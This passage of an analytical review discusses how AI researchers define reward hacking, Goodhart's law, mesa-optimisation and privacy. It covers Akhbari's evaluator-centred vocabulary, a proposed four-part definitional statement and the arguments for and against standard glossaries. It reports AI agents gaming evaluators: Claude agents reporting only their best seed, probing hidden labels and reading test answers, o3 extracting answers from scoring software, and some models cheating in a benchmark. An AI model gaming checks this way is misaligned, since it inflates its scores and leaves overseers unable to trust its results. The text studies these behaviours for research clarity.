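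*EvalSafetyGap* places its own audit of ten models mainly at the lowest levels. The models' capability scores range only from 0.86 to 0.92, while their scores for resisting attackers who get 100 attempts range from 0.15 to 0.52. But only two of the resistance scores come from directly reported figures. The paper estimated the rest, so the wider range may partly reflect the estimates.

The paper does not always follow its own vocabulary. Its table applying the four Goodhart variants lists "reward hacking and jailbreak evasion" as a proxy, although these are behaviours and the paper defines a proxy as a score or signal. The table also cites Gao and colleagues under the regressional variant, although they attributed most of the decline to the extremal one. However, the paper describes the table's entries as candidates that still need evidence.

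### Reward hacking as a weakness of the evaluator

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes systems in which AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and improve on the results. It divides such a system into eight parts: its agents, the operations available to them, their communication, their permissions, their shared state, the policy that controls the run, the starting conditions and the evaluator that scores the result. Researchers who report that one system beats another can then say which part they changed.

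Akhbari counts the evaluator as part of the system, since a score may improve because the research is better or because the score is easy to exploit. The "proxy-quality gap" is the absolute difference between the evaluator's score and the true quality of the result. He describes reward hacking as a failure of the evaluator's integrity (its protections against exploitation) or its variance control (how well it allows for chance). He illustrates this with exploits by a team of Claude agents that searched for better training methods.

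| What the agents did | What the evaluator lacked |
|---|---|
| Ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result | Control of variance |
| Submitted both possible labels for a hidden example to see which scored higher | Protection against leaks through the score |
| Ran the tests directly to obtain the answers | Isolation from the tests |
| Found shortcuts in the data, such as always giving the most frequent answer | Checks for shortcuts and contaminated data |

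A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights. Suppose a method scores 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across seeds. The best of 20 runs will score about 71.9 on average, even though the method is no better. An evaluator could remove this advantage by requiring the average of all 20 runs.

The vocabulary works well for METR's graphics task, where the evaluator lacked isolation because o3 could find the correct answer in the scoring software. Someone can make this diagnosis and fix the software without knowing how OpenAI trained o3.

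Defining reward hacking as a property of the evaluator works less well for differences between models. In Thaman's benchmark, some models used exploits and others never did, although all faced the same tasks and detection rules. A weakness in the evaluator made cheating possible, but it can't explain why only some models cheated. Akhbari's scheme records which model each agent uses, so a researcher could describe the difference, but this definition directs attention away from it.

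A large proxy-quality gap also doesn't necessarily mean poor selection, because an evaluator that overrates every result by the same amount still picks the best one. Akhbari uses the term "overfitting tax" for the loss from selecting results that a proxy overrates. The term overlaps heavily with "regressional Goodhart", so a paper intended to provide a common language also added a near-synonym.

### Stating the meaning in each paper

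*Rigor in AI* calls for "conceptual rigor" but proposes no definitions of its own for contested terms. Conceptual rigor requires authors to identify the concept they are studying, define it clearly, justify the choice and make a broad concept specific enough to measure. It includes "terminological rigor", which means avoiding words whose meanings could mislead readers about the concept. An author could therefore define "reward hacking" precisely and still fall short on terminological rigor if readers took "hacking" to imply intent.

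Authors writing about reward hacking, specification gaming and Goodhart's law could meet most of these demands in a short four-part statement. This format is a suggestion based on the disagreements between the studies, and *Rigor in AI* does not prescribe it.

- **Proxy:** the score that the behaviour raises.
- **Target:** what the score should represent, and whose intention decides this.
- **Relation to training:** whether training rewarded the behaviour, or that this is unknown.
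- **Judge:** who or what decided which cases count, and by what rule.

Here is how the statement might look for two studies and for the imaginary chatbot that flatters users.

| | METR's tests of o3 | Thaman's benchmark | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Score from METR's software | Completion of the job, as the grader checks it | Preference model's score |
| Target | Doing the task as METR intended | Completing the job honestly | Sound advice, as the developer intended |
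| Relation to training | METR's scores gave o3 no reward, and its training rewards are unknown | Unknown | Training optimised the model for this score |
| Judge | METR staff, who checked suspicious runs by hand | Software with fixed rules, and a hand check of 100 runs | Experts who assess the same business plans |

The third row would have shown Uuk and colleagues that the chess study could not establish reward hacking by their definition, because the models' training rewards were unknown. Results such as METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol would need a fifth row giving the rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated.

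For privacy, authors could name the property they tested and, if it is differential privacy, report ε and δ and say what counts as one entry. For mesa-optimisation, they could state what the model searches over and where its objective comes from. Readers could then distinguish a transformer that fits a line to the examples in its prompt from an agent that plans a route.

These statements are useful only if authors fill them in carefully. "Target: good behaviour" would satisfy the format, but readers would learn nothing from it. A target is also hard to describe in advance, because evaluators often discover what they failed to specify by seeing how a model might miss it.

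### The AI security agenda's ranking

Gekker and colleagues rank a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security, but it is not among their ten most important priorities. They interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the proposals. Seven more experts assessed how hard each proposal would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combined importance with the effort required and how much others were already doing, so the two rankings suggest that the experts saw a taxonomy as a fairly low-effort improvement rather than an urgent one.

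The ranking is a small group's judgement about AI security as a whole. The agenda's list of unclear terms omits reward hacking and mesa-optimisation, so the ranking is not direct evidence about either. The experts ranked only the broad proposal. Individual specialists later wrote the detailed recommendations, which include a glossary that records competing meanings, surveys of how different groups use terms, and a review of unclear wording in AI laws.

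Several people behind the agenda could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and two of them co-founded the company and own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour by AI agents. RAND, a research organisation that employed several authors, disclosed these interests to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias in the methods and recommendations.

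The conflict of interest is most serious for proposals that would create demand for the companies' services, such as specifications for red-teaming, which the agenda ranks second for cost-effectiveness. A glossary would bring Irregular much less business, but the conflict could still have affected the glossary's rank by moving other proposals up or down.

### Arguments against fixing definitions

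Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that "standardizing too early can suppress valuable diversity in approaches and thinking". An official definition of reward hacking written in 2016 would probably have referred to the reward used in training. Under that definition, METR would have needed either another word or a revised standard to describe the cheating it caught o3 doing in 2025. Those who want to reserve "reward hacking" for training would reply that METR should have used another word.

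A glossary can list several meanings for a term and change over time. NIST posted a corrected version of its taxonomy in April 2025, less than two weeks after approving it for publication. In June, NIST reported another error, on the page where the index of attacks begins, and a correction was pending. A voluntary document is much easier to revise than a definition in a statute. That is a reason to wait until a term's meaning is stable before legislators rely on it, and to pay somebody to maintain the glossary in the meantime.

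Standardising terms can also hide disagreements about substance, such as whose values an aligned system should serve. Gekker and colleagues advise glossary writers to record such disputes instead of trying to settle them by definition. Angel and Calo's dispute with Solove over privacy is similar, because a narrower definition could change who gets legal protection.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give a reason to keep research communities partly separate. Communities with different assumptions can pursue independent lines of work, whereas a forced synthesis might dilute both. For example, a single definition of privacy based on the mathematics of differential privacy would have left little room for contextual integrity, which explains why the medical assistant was wrong to reveal Maria's diagnosis. A definition based only on social norms would have given engineers no mathematical guarantee to prove.

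Separation also has drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers may reinvent ideas from the other field, and that problems belonging to both may receive no attention. They favour cooperation on shared problems without insisting that the communities or their philosophies merge. This kind of cooperation requires translating terms more than standardising them. A privacy engineer and a lawyer can both work on the hospital's assistant if each knows what the other means by "private".

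Agreeing on definitions can make papers less clear. *Rigor in AI* cites a hypothesis that researchers in fields with shared methodological standards follow good practice more often but report doing so less often. If the same happened with definitions, authors might stop stating what they meant by "reward hacking" because they assumed everybody knew. Outsiders would then find the papers harder to understand, which is an argument for briefly stating definitions even if a standard one exists.

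### Whether definitions change usage

*Rigor in AI* cites NIST's Text Retrieval Conference as an encouraging precedent. The conference standardised how researchers evaluate systems that find documents, and the paper credits it with reviving research on search engines and influencing web search. But the conference standardised evaluation methods rather than definitions, so its success is weak evidence that a glossary can change how people use words.

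In 2025, Byrnes objected to the broad use of the term "reward hacking", but at least one later report still uses it broadly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), which the research institute MIRI published in September 2026, defines reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. It applies the term to the circling boat, deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks by AI systems.

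Researchers may change a definition even when they cite it. Von Oswald and colleagues did this with mesa-optimisation, and Wang and colleagues did it with the definition of hackability from Skalse and colleagues. Publishing a definition therefore does not ensure consistent usage, but these examples do not show how much worse the confusion would be without one.

Gekker and colleagues suggest testing whether proposed definitions improve understanding among different audiences. For reward hacking, researchers could give two groups the same summary of a study, add the four-part statement for one group, and ask both whether the study found a flaw in the model's training reward. They could also count how authors use the term before and after a glossary appears to see whether it changed their writing.
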